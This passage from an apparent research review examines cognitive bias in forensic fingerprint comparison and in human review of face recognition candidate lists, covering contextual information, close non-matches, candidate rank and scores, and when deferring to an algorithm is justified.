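Five of the six changes in Dror and Charlton's experiment involved difficult pairs, and difficulty had a similar effect in the larger study. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to having to sort a continuous range of evidence into a few categories. As in the threshold model described earlier, a small shift changes the conclusion only when the evidence is close to the threshold, whether the shift comes from hearing about an alibi or from noticing one feature fewer on a second look.

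The retest data fit this explanation. In the first test, examiners agreed unanimously on whether they could make an identification for 257 of the 389 same-source pairs. On the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision for only two of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. Examiners mostly changed their decisions on pairs they had already disagreed about. An experimenter who chooses difficult pairs to detect bias will therefore also get more changes unrelated to bias, which makes a control condition even more important.

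Expectations also have more influence on what an examiner sees when a print is unclear, as seems to have happened when Green revised his reading of the Madrid print. In 2005, Dror and colleagues tested 27 students and found that emotional case details led them to declare more matches, but only when the prints were ambiguous.

Searston, Tangen and Eva found in 2015 that students declared more matches when the crime was serious, although they were no better or worse at telling matching prints from non-matching ones. This suggests that the seriousness of the crime lowered their threshold for declaring a match.

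In *A biased opinion*, Stevenage and Bennett trained 48 students using commentaries by fingerprint experts and gave each student 72 comparisons. Each pair of prints came with the result of a DNA test in the same fictitious case, which was a match, no match or unclear. To make the comparisons harder without changing the prints, they showed each pair to half the students for only two seconds, while the others could study the prints for as long as they liked.

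The DNA results influenced the students more under time pressure. Misleading results lowered the students' accuracy when they were otherwise performing well, and correct results raised it when they were performing less well. This improvement is also bias, because a fingerprint conclusion that follows the DNA result adds no independent evidence.

The researchers randomly assigned students to the two time limits, so the experiment supports the view that difficulty itself increases the influence of context. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in a laboratory, where examiners have years of practice and do not have to decide after a two-second look.

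### When context had no effect or encouraged caution

Hall and Player (2008) tested far more examiners than Dror's group had and found no clear bias. Their 70 volunteers from London's Metropolitan Police compared a poor partial print on a £50 note with a full set of known prints. The researchers told half of them that the case was a forgery and the other half that it was a murder. The examiners felt the case details had affected them, but their conclusions did not differ between the two groups.

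*A biased opinion* summarises objections to Hall and Player's experiment by Dror, who doubted that every participant had noticed the case details, and by Saks, who pointed out that participants could have discussed the experiment with each other. A murder is more serious than a forgery, but neither crime suggests whether this particular suspect left the print, whereas a confession does. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of seriousness on this comparison, but it has little bearing on the effect of information that suggests whether the suspect left the print.

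The seriousness of a crime may still affect the earlier decision about whether a print is good enough to compare. In a 2015 study, Earwaker and colleagues asked participants to make this decision for 20 prints. Participants accepted more poor prints when they believed the case was a murder, and rejected more adequate ones when they believed it was a theft from a car.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) studied how another examiner's opinion influences fingerprint comparisons. They asked 43 fingerprint experts and 86 novices to check six comparisons, half of them true matches. Fifteen of the experts received no earlier conclusions. Another 12 received conclusions said to come from a competent examiner, and the remaining 16 received conclusions they believed an internationally recognised expert had reached in a real case.

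The experts who received earlier conclusions gave fewer definite answers and made fewer errors than those who did not. The context still biased their judgments, since they were especially likely to answer "inconclusive" when the earlier examiner had done so. Novices were more easily influenced. However, when experts cautiously answered "inconclusive" to a true match, they missed an identification, which did not count as an error.

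In a smaller 2009 experiment, Langenburg had six experts check conclusions when they knew both the earlier answer and who had given it. They caught all nine false identifications but repeated all six mistaken exclusions. By comparison, Ulery and colleagues estimated that an examiner working independently would repeat another's mistaken exclusion about 19 percent of the time. Six exclusions are too few to give a reliable rate, and they may have been unusually hard, but the result suggests that checkers scrutinise colleagues' identifications more closely than their exclusions.

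Cooper and Meterko's 2019 systematic review covered 29 studies of cognitive bias in forensic science, 11 of them on fingerprints. Among the 29, 11 studies tested whether information about the suspect or crime influenced practitioners or trainees, and nine of those found an effect. The concern about bias therefore does not rest on Dror's experiments alone. But this count does not measure the size of the effect, and it gives a study of five examiners the same weight as a study of 70.

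### Examiners who know they are being tested

Dror argues that people behave differently when they know they are being assessed, and compares the problem to judging someone's normal driving from a driving test. An examiner who suspects that an experiment concerns bias might ignore a confession that would have been influential in a real case, or choose "inconclusive" to avoid an embarrassing mistake. The examiners in the experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim may have been cautious because they suspected a test of bias or because they are cautious in their everyday work, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

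Dror's own experiments hid different facts from the examiners. Those who heard the Mayfield story did not know that their test had begun. But they thought they were looking at the famous print from that case, in which the error was already known, so no suspect's liberty seemed to depend on their answer. In the second experiment, the examiners did not know that the cases were their own, but they knew that somebody would assess their answers. Laboratory heads had told them that their conclusions would contribute to an assessment of "problematic prints". The same description accompanied the control pairs, and Charlton accepts that the control condition was not free of context.

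The examiners in the study by Ulery and colleagues knew they were taking part in research, which could also have distorted the baseline. If this made them more careful, everyday inconsistency is higher than one conclusion in ten, and the changes in the covert experiments are less surprising than they look. If they took less care because no real case depended on the result, the baseline is too high and the covert results are more striking.

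A large covert experiment would avoid much of this uncertainty but is hard to arrange. Researchers need examiners who agree in advance to a hidden test, access to those examiners' old cases, and managers willing to secretly include the old prints in their current work. They would also need about 250 independent trials in each condition, roughly ten times as many as Dror and Charlton had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between rates of changed conclusions of 8.3 and 16.7 percent.

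## How rank and score affect fingerprint examiners

A manager can withhold a confession or an alibi from an examiner, but a candidate list is harder to withhold because the examiner needs it to do the comparison. The list usually includes ranks and scores. An examiner who wrongly identifies the top candidate may have given its rank too much weight, or the candidate's print may have looked enough like the latent print to mislead anyone. These explanations call for different remedies, and the main experiments on candidate lists only partly distinguish between them.

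### Why larger databases produce more close non-matches

Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one finger in 50 million resembles a particular latent print closely enough to mislead an examiner. The databases the FBI searched in the Mayfield case held prints from more than 47 million people, or about 470 million fingers, so the expected number of misleading prints in a search of all of them would be 9.4. If detectives instead had five suspects from ordinary police work, the examiner would compare 50 fingers, and the expected number would be 0.000001.

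If misleading prints were a hundred times rarer, the database would contain an average of 0.094 per search, and about one search in 11 would include at least one. The expected number for the five suspects would also be a hundred times smaller. Whatever the true frequency, the database search covers 9.4 million times as many fingers, so its expected number of misleading prints is 9.4 million times as high.

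Most of those 470 million prints never reach examiners, but the misleading ones are the most likely to reach them. In *Coping with Close Non-Matches in Latent Print Comparison (re-)Training*, Eldridge, De Donno and colleagues (2022) expect examiners to meet close non-matches more often as databases grow. They add that training and proficiency tests rarely include such pairs, so examiners have little chance to learn when they are likely to be fooled.

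### How often examiners identify a close non-match

Koehler and Liu (2020), in *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, reported the results of a compulsory online test taken by 125 Chinese fingerprint agencies. The test included two close non-matches, each with eight points that agreed and one that did not. Examiners made false identifications in 17 of 107 responses to one pair (15.9 percent) and 27 of 96 responses to the other (28.1 percent), or 21.7 percent overall. Many examiners who erred noted no important difference between the prints. A smaller share saw differences but often dismissed them as unimportant, as the FBI's examiners had done with Mayfield's print.

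The instructions discouraged "inconclusive" answers, as Chinese casework does. This pushed unsure examiners to decide one way or the other, which probably produced more false identifications than would occur in a laboratory that uses "inconclusive" freely. However, examiners elsewhere have also wrongly called one of these pairs a match. Eldridge and colleagues report that 11 of 124 examiners (8.9 percent) did so in a 2013 study by Neumann and colleagues, as did three of 29 (10.3 percent) in a later study by Liu and colleagues. Both rates are lower than Koehler and Liu's 15.9 percent, but chance could account for the differences.

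Examiners have found other close non-matches much easier to reject. In a 2012 study by Langenburg and colleagues, 158 experts had a false identification rate of 2.2 percent when the test included five close non-matches from a search of about 600 million fingerprint images. Ulery and colleagues, who chose pairs comparable to those from a search of more than 58 million people, found a rate of 0.1 percent. A large database therefore makes a very difficult pair more likely, but most of the wrong candidates are much easier to reject than the two in the Chinese test.

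The National Institute of Justice describes another experiment in which 56 experts made 2,282 comparisons using 200 pairs of prints, half of them close non-matches. The experts were right 91 percent of the time and could generally tell when they were likely to be wrong. These results are reassuring, but the 91 percent figure doesn't separate false identifications from missed matches, so it doesn't show how often the experts identified the wrong person.

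The error rate limits how much an identification can prove. If examiners always identified the true source but also wrongly matched 0.1 percent of non-matching prints, an identification would have a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000. If they wrongly matched 21.7 percent, the ratio would be 4.6. The lower value applies only when an innocent candidate's print is as close as those in the Chinese test, and a court usually cannot know whether it is. In the abstract of their full paper, reproduced in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), Koehler and Liu conclude that the value of a reported identification "may be severely diminished" when the risk of a close non-match is high.

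### Moving the true match up and down the list

The close non-match tests show how often resemblance misleads examiners, but they did not vary a candidate's rank. Dror and Wertheim varied it by sending altered candidate lists to 23 working fingerprint examiners through the software the examiners used for remote casework. The examiners did not know they were in an experiment.

Each examiner received 160 latent prints of medium or low quality, half with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20. The candidates came from a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints. For every latent print, the researchers prepared five versions of the list. One version left out the true match, and the other four placed it first, near the top (second or third), low down (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received different versions, and they had to reach a conclusion about every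 candidate, even after making an identification. This produced 55,200 comparisons.

The lists contained the true match unusually often. Dror and Wertheim's totals show that it appeared on 1,832 of the 3,680 lists, almost exactly half, although they said that, as in ordinary work, most lists did not contain it. Examiners who kept finding matches may have started to expect them.

The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 true matches (27.4 percent), either by excluding the right person or by answering "inconclusive". They missed 26.2 percent of the matches at the top of the list, 28.3 percent of those near the top, 31.3 percent of those low down and 26.3 percent of those in last place. These differences were not statistically significant.

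Examiners spent longer on the true match when it was first in the list than when the same print appeared anywhere else. This held even in comparison with last place, where the recorded times were too long because they included time spent submitting the finished list.

Dror and Wertheim found that examiners also missed more matches when they compared the prints quickly, especially matches ranked below the top position. They concluded that examiners spend less time on a candidate when it is ranked low, and so miss more matches. But examiners did not miss more of the lower-ranked matches overall, which they should have done if this were the full explanation.

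The statistical model in their report suggests why. It estimates the chance of a miss from the comparison time and whether the match was first or lower down. At one fairly short comparison time, it predicts that examiners will miss 35 percent of top matches and 41 percent of lower ones. At a longer time, it predicts that they will miss 22 percent of top matches and 17 percent of lower ones. The advantage of being first therefore reverses on slow comparisons, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Dror and Wertheim described the effect of position as diminishing with time and did not discuss this reversal.

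Comparing only the quick decisions is also risky, because the examiners chose how long to spend. They usually took longer over the top candidate, so the top matches they settled quickly may have been unusually clear, while the quickly settled lower matches may have included more difficult prints. A difference in misses could then come from the difficulty of the prints, even though the researchers assigned the positions fairly.

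Dror, Wertheim and two colleagues published the first experiment in 2012 as a journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*. The 2011 report also describes two more experiments of about the same size, with new prints.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers varied | Position of the true match | Order of the candidates and spread of the scores | Position of the true match, order of the candidates and spread of the scores |
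| Lists containing the true match | 1,832 | 1,224 | 1,832 |
| True matches missed | 502 (27.4%) | 304 (24.8%) | 285 (15.6%) |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |

The third experiment, the closest to a repeat of the first, weakens the case that rank affects missed matches. The position of the true match again had no overall effect on how often examiners missed it, and this time it had no significant effect on how long they looked at it either. Dror and Wertheim also reached a more complicated model by removing terms that did not improve its fit. In that model, position did have effects, but they depended on the comparison time and the scores, and the main ones were the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Together, the experiments provide some evidence that examiners look longer at a match in first place, but little evidence that they find it more often there.

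### Rank or resemblance

In the first experiment, most of the 49 false identifications were of candidates in the top two positions, but Dror and Wertheim treated 37 of the 49 as probable clerical errors, such as double-clicking a button. In those cases, the examiner had reported more than one identification on the same list, although only one candidate could be the source. The other 12, about one for every 307 lists, were also concentrated at the top of the rankings.

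Dror and Wertheim were right to report the results both ways, because a careless click may result from bias if an examiner pays less attention after seeing the top-ranked print. But neither version shows that rank caused the errors. The software ranked the non-matching candidates by similarity, so those near the top probably looked more like the latent print than lower ones did. An examiner who could not see the ranking might have made the same mistakes.

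The researchers replied by pointing to the lists that contained the true match. They argued that if resemblance alone caused false identifications, these errors would occur only on lists without the true match, because otherwise the true match would resemble the latent print most closely. But examiners sometimes identified the wrong person's print when it ranked above the true match, so the researchers concluded that position must have contributed.

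This argument does not remove the problem. The examiners had to judge every candidate, and the true match might not have looked the most convincing. With the threshold of 7 used earlier, suppose that a stranger at the top of the list provides evidence of 7.2, while the true match in eighth place provides only 6.5 because the latent print is smudged. An examiner who ignores rank will still identify the stranger and miss the right person. Such cases are plausible because examiners in the experiment failed to identify more than a quarter of the true matches. Adding the true match to a list also leaves the other candidates in order of similarity, so the strangers at the top are still the most likely to mislead.

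The clerical errors weaken the argument further. On the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, examiners made four false identifications, all of candidates ranked above it. Dror and Wertheim emphasised these cases, but none remained after they removed the probable clerical errors. This means that in each case the examiner had also identified at least one other candidate on the same list, who may have been the right person. A few errors remained on the 10-candidate lists, again near the top, but the link with position was not statistically significant.

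The second experiment offers a better test. The description of its method mentions only changes to the scores, but the results compare lists in the original order with lists the researchers had shuffled. Shuffling assigned the software's ranks and scores to random candidates, so if false identifications still occurred mainly at the top of the list, resemblance could not explain the pattern.

Examiners made 31 false identifications in this experiment, and these too were concentrated near the top of the list. Dror and Wertheim analysed the shuffled and unshuffled lists together and did not report where the errors fell on the shuffled ones, but their model gives some evidence that those errors were also concentrated near the top. Among the 10-candidate lists, the odds of a false identification were about 3.4 times as high on shuffled lists. If half of those lists were shuffled, about 12 of their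 16 false identifications came from shuffled lists. The estimated odds also fell by about 70 percent with each step down the list. Such a steep decline would be unlikely if 12 of the 16 errors had been spread evenly over ten positions.

This is the report's best evidence that a candidate's place on the list, and not just its resemblance to the latent print, can contribute to a false identification, but it is indirect and rests on very few errors. The 20-candidate lists showed no increase after shuffling, and the researchers did not say how many of the 31 errors were probably clerical. Even a clear result would not have separated the effect of rank from that of score, because the candidate that was moved to the top of a shuffled list also received a high score.

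A direct test would put the same close non-match first on some examiners' lists and tenth on others', with the scores hidden. The prints would have to be difficult enough to produce a useful number of errors. If examiners wrongly identified such a print 20 percent of the time when it was listed tenth and 30 percent when it was listed first, researchers would need about 300 decisions at each position for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Suitable prints are now easier to find because Eldridge and colleagues assembled about 5,500 latent prints from 100 volunteers, searched for lookalikes in several large databases, and stored the results in a library for training and research.

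### Whether scores matter

Dror and Wertheim's evidence about scores is less clear than the abstract of their report suggests. The abstract states that examiners were "unaffected by the scores of the matching prints". Dror and Wertheim tested the influence of scores by spreading them further apart on some lists, which gave some candidates artificially high scores. This had no significant overall effect on missed matches in the second or third experiment. But examiners may respond to which candidate has the highest score, or to whether a score looks high, without being much affected by the gaps between scores.

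Other results in the same report suggest that scores may matter. In the second experiment, examiners were less likely to miss true matches with higher scores, perhaps partly because those matches were clearer. Clarity is a weaker explanation for the results on the shuffled lists, where the software's score no longer described the print beside it. The average score shown with a true match was 1,539 on those lists, compared with 2,936 on the unshuffled ones, and the odds of missing the match were almost 1.5 times as high. Dror and Wertheim suggested that examiners were deferring to the score. The examiners could equally have been responding to rank, since shuffling changed both, and in the third experiment shuffling had no overall effect on missed matches.

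In the third experiment, examiners looked longer at true matches with higher scores, and Dror and Wertheim described scores as "very important" to viewing time. Position affected viewing time in the first experiment but not in this one. On a normal list, the candidate with the highest score is also in first place, so an examiner's attention could follow either the score or the position. The experiments do not justify treating scores as harmless and removing only the ranking.

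Later summaries have sometimes made the findings sound more definite than they were. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) wrote in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, an article mainly about face candidate lists, that the researchers had randomised the order of the search results and that examiners more often declared the top print a match, whether or not it was one. In the first experiment, however, the researchers changed only the position of the true match, and examiners did not identify it significantly more often when it was first. False identifications clustered at the top, but the software had placed the most similar prints from other people there.

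### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes the Dutch national police's candidate list, which shows the stored prints, file numbers and scores but hides names and other irrelevant details. The police were considering whether to also remove the scores and shuffle the candidates. Gibb and Riemen did not report a trial of this change and called for more research on how it would affect examiners' conclusions and work. Stewart and Kukucka later wrote that some examiners had "advocated" the change, which is stronger than Gibb and Riemen's wording.

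The proposal would address a weakness of ranked lists. Gibb and Riemen warn that if 95 percent of a system's successful searches have the right person in first place, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. Matches they overlook lower down don't count as successful searches, so the share of successes in first place looks higher than it should, which could reinforce the habit.

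But a ranking contains useful information. Dror and Wertheim noted that randomising the order of the list would be technically simple, but thought it "far from clear" that laboratories should do it. Researchers would first have to find out whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them.

How much time shuffling a candidate list adds depends on the laboratory's procedures. Some laboratories let examiners stop once they have made an identification, as Green did after identifying Mayfield. Suppose that a list has 20 candidates, that 95 percent of true matches are in first place and that the rest are spread evenly over the other positions. An examiner who starts at the top and recognises every match will need an average of 1.5 comparisons to find one, compared with 10.5 on a shuffled list. But if only one search in ten contains a match, the examiner must go through all 20 candidates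 in the other nine. Shuffling then raises the average over all searches only from 18.2 comparisons to 19.1, or about 5 percent.

That estimate assumes examiners already compare the lower candidates properly. If examiners now skim or skip them, a shuffled list could take much longer, but the extra time would include comparisons they should have been making anyway. In a laboratory that requires a full comparison of every candidate, as Dror and Wertheim's experiments did, shuffling would add no comparisons.

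The effect on missed matches is harder to predict. Suppose examiners using a ranked list miss 5 percent of true matches in first place and 30 percent of those lower down. If 95 percent of true matches are in first place, examiners miss 6.25 percent overall. With a shuffled list, they might spread their attention more evenly and find more of the matches that the software had ranked low. But they might also give less time to the candidates most likely to be right. If they then missed more than 6.25 percent of all true matches, the laboratory would lose more matches than it gained. The second and third experiments do not show which outcome is more likely, since examiners missed more matches on shuffled lists in one and not in the other. Those lists also displayed misleading scores, which a laboratory that adopted the Dutch idea would remove.

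Repeated searches can recover some missed matches without shuffling the lists. In the Netherlands, when the first search finds nothing, another examiner revises the marked features and searches again, and the most important marks go through up to three rounds. If three examiners each independently missed 27.4 percent of true matches, the rate in Dror and Wertheim's first experiment, all three would miss about 2 percent. The real figure would be higher, because a print that is too unclear for one examiner is likely to be difficult for the others, and all three work from lists in order of similarity.

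If an examiner finds a possible match, two more examiners each compare the latent print with that single candidate. They have no list to work through, so the candidate's rank is less likely to influence them, although they can tell that a colleague thought the candidate worth checking. Gibb and Riemen give no error rates from before and after these changes. Riemen manages the Dutch system and represents the police on a users' board of IDEMIA, a company that sells fingerprint technology, although the article declares that this does not conflict with its aims.

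The Dutch police also now use software to mark the features of the latent print for the first search, and an examiner corrects them if that search fails. Gibb and Riemen cite US government tests in which this worked about as well as marking by trained examiners. But a laboratory that lets software mark the features loses the kind of record that exposed Green's changes to the Madrid print, unless examiners write down their own analysis first. The Dutch system requires this before it displays the candidate's print for a full comparison.

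Hiding scores and shuffling the candidate list could reduce the influence of the software's ranking on an examiner, and showing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision might preserve some of their value. Searching a large database would still risk turning up close non-matches, however, and neither change would make them easier to reject. Mayfield's print was fourth on its list and would have looked just as similar in any other position.

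## How people judge candidates from face recognition searches

The reviewer of a face recognition search compares the probe image with the photographs on the candidate list. Many systems also display a score for each candidate and whatever the database holds about that person, which may include a criminal record.

Fingerprint examiners train for years, but many people who review face searches have no formal training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report that found only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. Untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

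### Why unfamiliar faces are hard to match

People are very good at recognising faces they know and much worse at comparing photographs of strangers. Lighting, expression and age can make two photographs of one person look different, and two strangers can look alike. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports error rates of up to 20 percent, even with high-quality photographs taken under even lighting, with similar expressions and poses. Professional experience does not necessarily help. In an experiment in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else.

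Judging a candidate list is even harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists like those Australian passport staff check to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. The researchers used real application photographs to search more than a million passport images and took the eight most similar faces for each. On half the lists, they replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the faces so that position didn't reveal rank.

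In the first experiment, 36 students gave the right answer for 45.1 percent of the lists with adult applicants and 39.0 percent of those with children. The second experiment set a limit of 18 seconds per list and compared three groups:

| Group | Number tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check candidate lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
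| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The applicant was missing from half the lists, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. This would have caught no fraud, but it would never have picked out an innocent face. The passport officers checked an average of 60 lists a day at work, yet those with longer service were no more accurate. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

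Ageing explains some of the difficulty, since the two photographs of each adult in the first experiment were taken almost ten years apart on average. But it cannot explain why people picked someone from lists that did not include the applicant. White and colleagues attribute those errors to the size of the database, which let the software select lookalikes from millions of faces. Participants could not see the ranking, so their mistakes show how hard the comparison is even without the errors that automation bias could add.

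Reviewers' mistakes also limit the accuracy of the whole system. In a test on police photographs, the software used in the experiment had placed the right person among its top eight candidates about 90 percent of the time. If a reviewer then recognises that person half the time, the search succeeds in only about 45 percent of cases.

Agencies can ask the software for longer candidate lists, which are more likely to include the right person but also give the reviewer more wrong faces to reject. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found that lists of 100 images led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches than shorter lists, among both inexperienced and experienced reviewers. Reviewers also took longer and felt less confident. Their correct answers tended to come quickly, and when they searched the list without finding a match, they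 resorted to guesses that were often wrong.

A longer list can therefore make the search as a whole less successful. Suppose that lengthening a list raises the chance of including the right person from 90 to 95 percent, but lowers the reviewer's chance of spotting that person, when listed, from 60 to 50 percent. The overall success rate falls from 54 to 47.5 percent.

### Random scores and criminal records

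Stewart and Kukucka tested whether the information displayed beside a face changes how people judge it. They recruited 156 adults in the United States through an online platform and told them that the study compared two face recognition programs. The researchers excluded seven people who guessed the study's real purpose, which left 149. Each participant reviewed one search from each program. Each search began with a real surveillance image of a crime suspect and returned three candidates, presumably innocent people whom the researchers had found through online image searches.

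In one search, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly assigned each candidate one detail about his past: he had convictions for similar crimes, had been in prison when the crime took place, or had served in the US Coast Guard. Participants rated how closely each face resembled the probe image, from 1 to 7, then chose the man they thought had committed the crime or answered "none of them".

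| Information beside the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who chose a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% (38 of 110) |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% (35 of 110) |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% (37 of 110) |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% (43 of 84) |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% (22 of 84) |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% (19 of 84) |

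Participants rated a face as more similar when it had a higher score, but they were no more likely to choose it. Part of the effect on ratings may have come from position, because the researchers shuffled the faces but always showed the score of 98 first. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on choices, because with only 110 choices, the true share choosing the top-scored face could be anywhere from about 26 to 44 percent.

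All three scores were high, which may have led participants to think the robber was probably on the list. About 74 percent of participants chose someone, and all of them were wrong. No comparison group saw the same faces without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores encouraged people to choose someone.

A criminal record clearly affected whom participants chose. It had a weaker effect on how similar the faces seemed, and the overall difference between the three ratings narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The effects may differ because participants had to say who committed the crime. A man with robbery convictions may be somewhat more likely to commit another robbery, so participants could have considered his record without seeing any greater resemblance. That would still be a mistake for a reviewer whose job is to compare faces, because investigators may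 count the record again when they weigh the rest of the evidence.

The man with a perfect alibi was chosen slightly more often than the man from the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive participants noticed he had been in prison but not when. The results of their attention check are consistent with this. They had planned to exclude anyone who misjudged more than one of six statements about the candidates, but only 21 of the 149 participants met that standard, so they kept everyone. Such inattention usually hides differences between randomly assigned conditions, so it is unlikely to have created the effect of the criminal record. It casts more doubt on the findings of no effect, including the one for the alibi.

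The faces in the search with scores were all White and those in the search with personal details were all Black, while 69 percent of participants were White. People generally find faces of another race harder to match, and bias affects difficult judgments more easily. The experiment therefore cannot show that a criminal record influences people more than a score does. But race does not explain the result within either search, because the researchers randomly assigned the scores and personal details among men of the same race.

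No list contained the real suspect, so the experiment measured only how often reviewers misidentified innocent people. It does not show whether a high score would help them find a guilty person or a low one would lead them to overlook him. A reviewer for the journal that published Stewart and Kukucka's article added that participants saw only one list of each kind and had no chance to learn how reliable the scores were. The reviewer also noted that forensic facial examiners compare faces feature by feature, often over long periods and sometimes with colleagues. That is a good reason not to apply the percentages to specialists, but it matters less for an untrained investigator who looks through a candidate list alone.

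### When people hear the answer first

Some systems go further than giving a score and tell the reviewer whether two faces match. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested the effect of such statements on 376 paid volunteers. After excluding 33 who made mistakes with pairs of celebrity faces, they analysed the others' judgments of 12 pairs of strangers' faces. Volunteers rated each pair on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the photographs showed different people to absolutely certain that they showed the same person.

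One group of volunteers saw only the faces. The other two groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which one group believed came from a computer and the other believed came from another human. For each pair of faces, half the volunteers in each of these two groups saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels were right only half the time.

The labels shifted the ratings by a full step, the distance between "not sure" and "somewhat certain this is the same person". Volunteers said they trusted a computer's identification more than a human's, but labels from either source influenced them equally. The effect may therefore come more from hearing an answer in advance than from any particular trust in computers.

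Howard and colleagues found that the labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before they called a pair a match, which corresponds to a lower or higher value of *t* in the threshold model described earlier. They found no decline in volunteers' ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Fysh and Bindemann had found a similar influence and suggested that labels distract people from the faces. Distraction alone should have reduced that ability, so a reviewer can be biased even when studying both faces carefully.

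*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with members of the public on whether good advice helps, a question that studies using useless labels cannot answer. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces without help, then another 84 with advice from a simulated system. The researchers based the advice on the output of a real face recognition network. The network made no mistakes on these pairs, so they added errors. In most of the experiments, they added them to the pairs that were hardest for the network to classify.

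In the first experiment, the system was right 97.6 percent of the time, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75.5 percent without its advice to 83.5 percent with it, still far below the system's. Aided participants averaged about 14 mistakes in 84 judgments, while the system made two. At most two of a participant's mistakes could have come from accepting the system's errors, so about 12 must have come from overruling it when it was right.

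That is the opposite of automation bias, but participants showed that bias too. On the few pairs where the system was wrong, they did worse than people who had judged the same pairs without advice. In another experiment, one version of the system erred only on easy pairs, which at least 89 percent of unaided people had judged correctly. Accuracy on those pairs also fell when the system gave wrong advice. Carragher and Hancock had expected participants to correct these obvious errors and so outperform this version of the system, but participants averaged 82.9 percent with its help, while the system alone scored 90.5 percent.

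Showing a similarity value with each decision did not significantly improve performance. Participants also did not follow advice blindly, since a system that was right only 54.8 percent of the time barely changed their accuracy, even when they did not know how poor it was. They could apparently tell that a system was unreliable overall, but had much more trouble identifying which individual decisions were wrong.

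Encouraging people to trust the system more would help them accept its correct advice, but it would also lead them to accept more of its errors. In a follow-up experiment, 160 people received advice from a simulated system that was right 95 percent of the time, and their average accuracy rose from 82.2 to 91.3 percent. Those who said they trusted the system improved more, but they also made more mistakes on the pairs it got wrong. Fifteen participants got a perfect score with its help, so a person can improve on a good system, but the participants' average was still below the system's own accuracy.

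### When deference is justified

These results support the earlier objection that a person may be right to defer to a more accurate system. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, participants would have done better if they had copied all of the system's answers.

The objection has become stronger as the software has improved. In a 2014 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leading algorithms searched 1.6 million police photographs and placed the right person in the top ten for 80 to 97 percent of targets, depending on the algorithm. By 2024, many of the best algorithms exceeded 99.9 percent accuracy in NIST's tests of one-to-one comparison with high-quality images. These figures come from different tasks, so they do not measure the improvement directly, but few people could come close to the 2024 accuracy.

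A short calculation shows when deference pays. Let *s* be the system's accuracy and *r* the reviewer's on a yes-or-no comparison, and suppose that they make their errors independently. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

*s*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *s*)]

In the first experiment, the system's accuracy was 0.976 and the unaided reviewer's was 0.755. At those accuracies, the system would be right in 93 percent of the cases where the two disagree, so a reviewer who knew nothing else about a disputed pair should accept the system's answer. If the system's accuracy fell to 0.6 while the reviewer's stayed at about 0.75, the system would be right in only a third of disagreements.

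A poor probe image could reduce the software's accuracy this much. The highest accuracy figures come from clear photographs, whereas an image from a surveillance camera may be blurred or badly lit, or may show only part of a face. But poor images make the task harder for people too. If accuracy fell to 0.6 for both the software and the reviewer, neither's judgment would deserve priority, and it would often be sensible to reject the image as too poor to use. To decide which judgment should have priority, an agency needs to know how accurate its software and its own reviewers are on images like the ones they actually search. A NIST score for passport-style photographs isn't enough.

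A search can also go wrong because the right person is not in the database. Suppose an agency runs 100 searches, the right person is in the database for 30 of them, and the software ranks that person first in all 30. A reviewer who always accepts the top candidate will pick the right person 30 times and an innocent person 70 times. The agency could set a minimum score for candidates, but a high minimum would also exclude some true matches. Accurate ranking therefore does not justify accepting the top candidate when nobody knows whether the right person is in the database.

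Deference also removes an independent check. Suppose the software's result has a likelihood ratio of 100, and a reviewer who has not seen it reaches a conclusion with a likelihood ratio of 10. If their errors are independent, the combined ratio is 1,000. If the reviewer copies the software, the combined ratio remains 100, but a detective or court may believe that two separate examinations agree.

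Combining independent judgments from a person and an algorithm can be more accurate than relying on either alone. *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (UNSW, 2018) describes a test in which researchers combined one examiner's responses with those of the leading algorithm and obtained perfect accuracy, which neither had achieved alone. One perfect result does not guarantee the same in casework, and people and algorithms tend to struggle with some of the same faces, which reduces the benefit. Carragher and Hancock suggest that agencies consider having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer, then combining the two judgments according to how accurate each has been in similar conditions.

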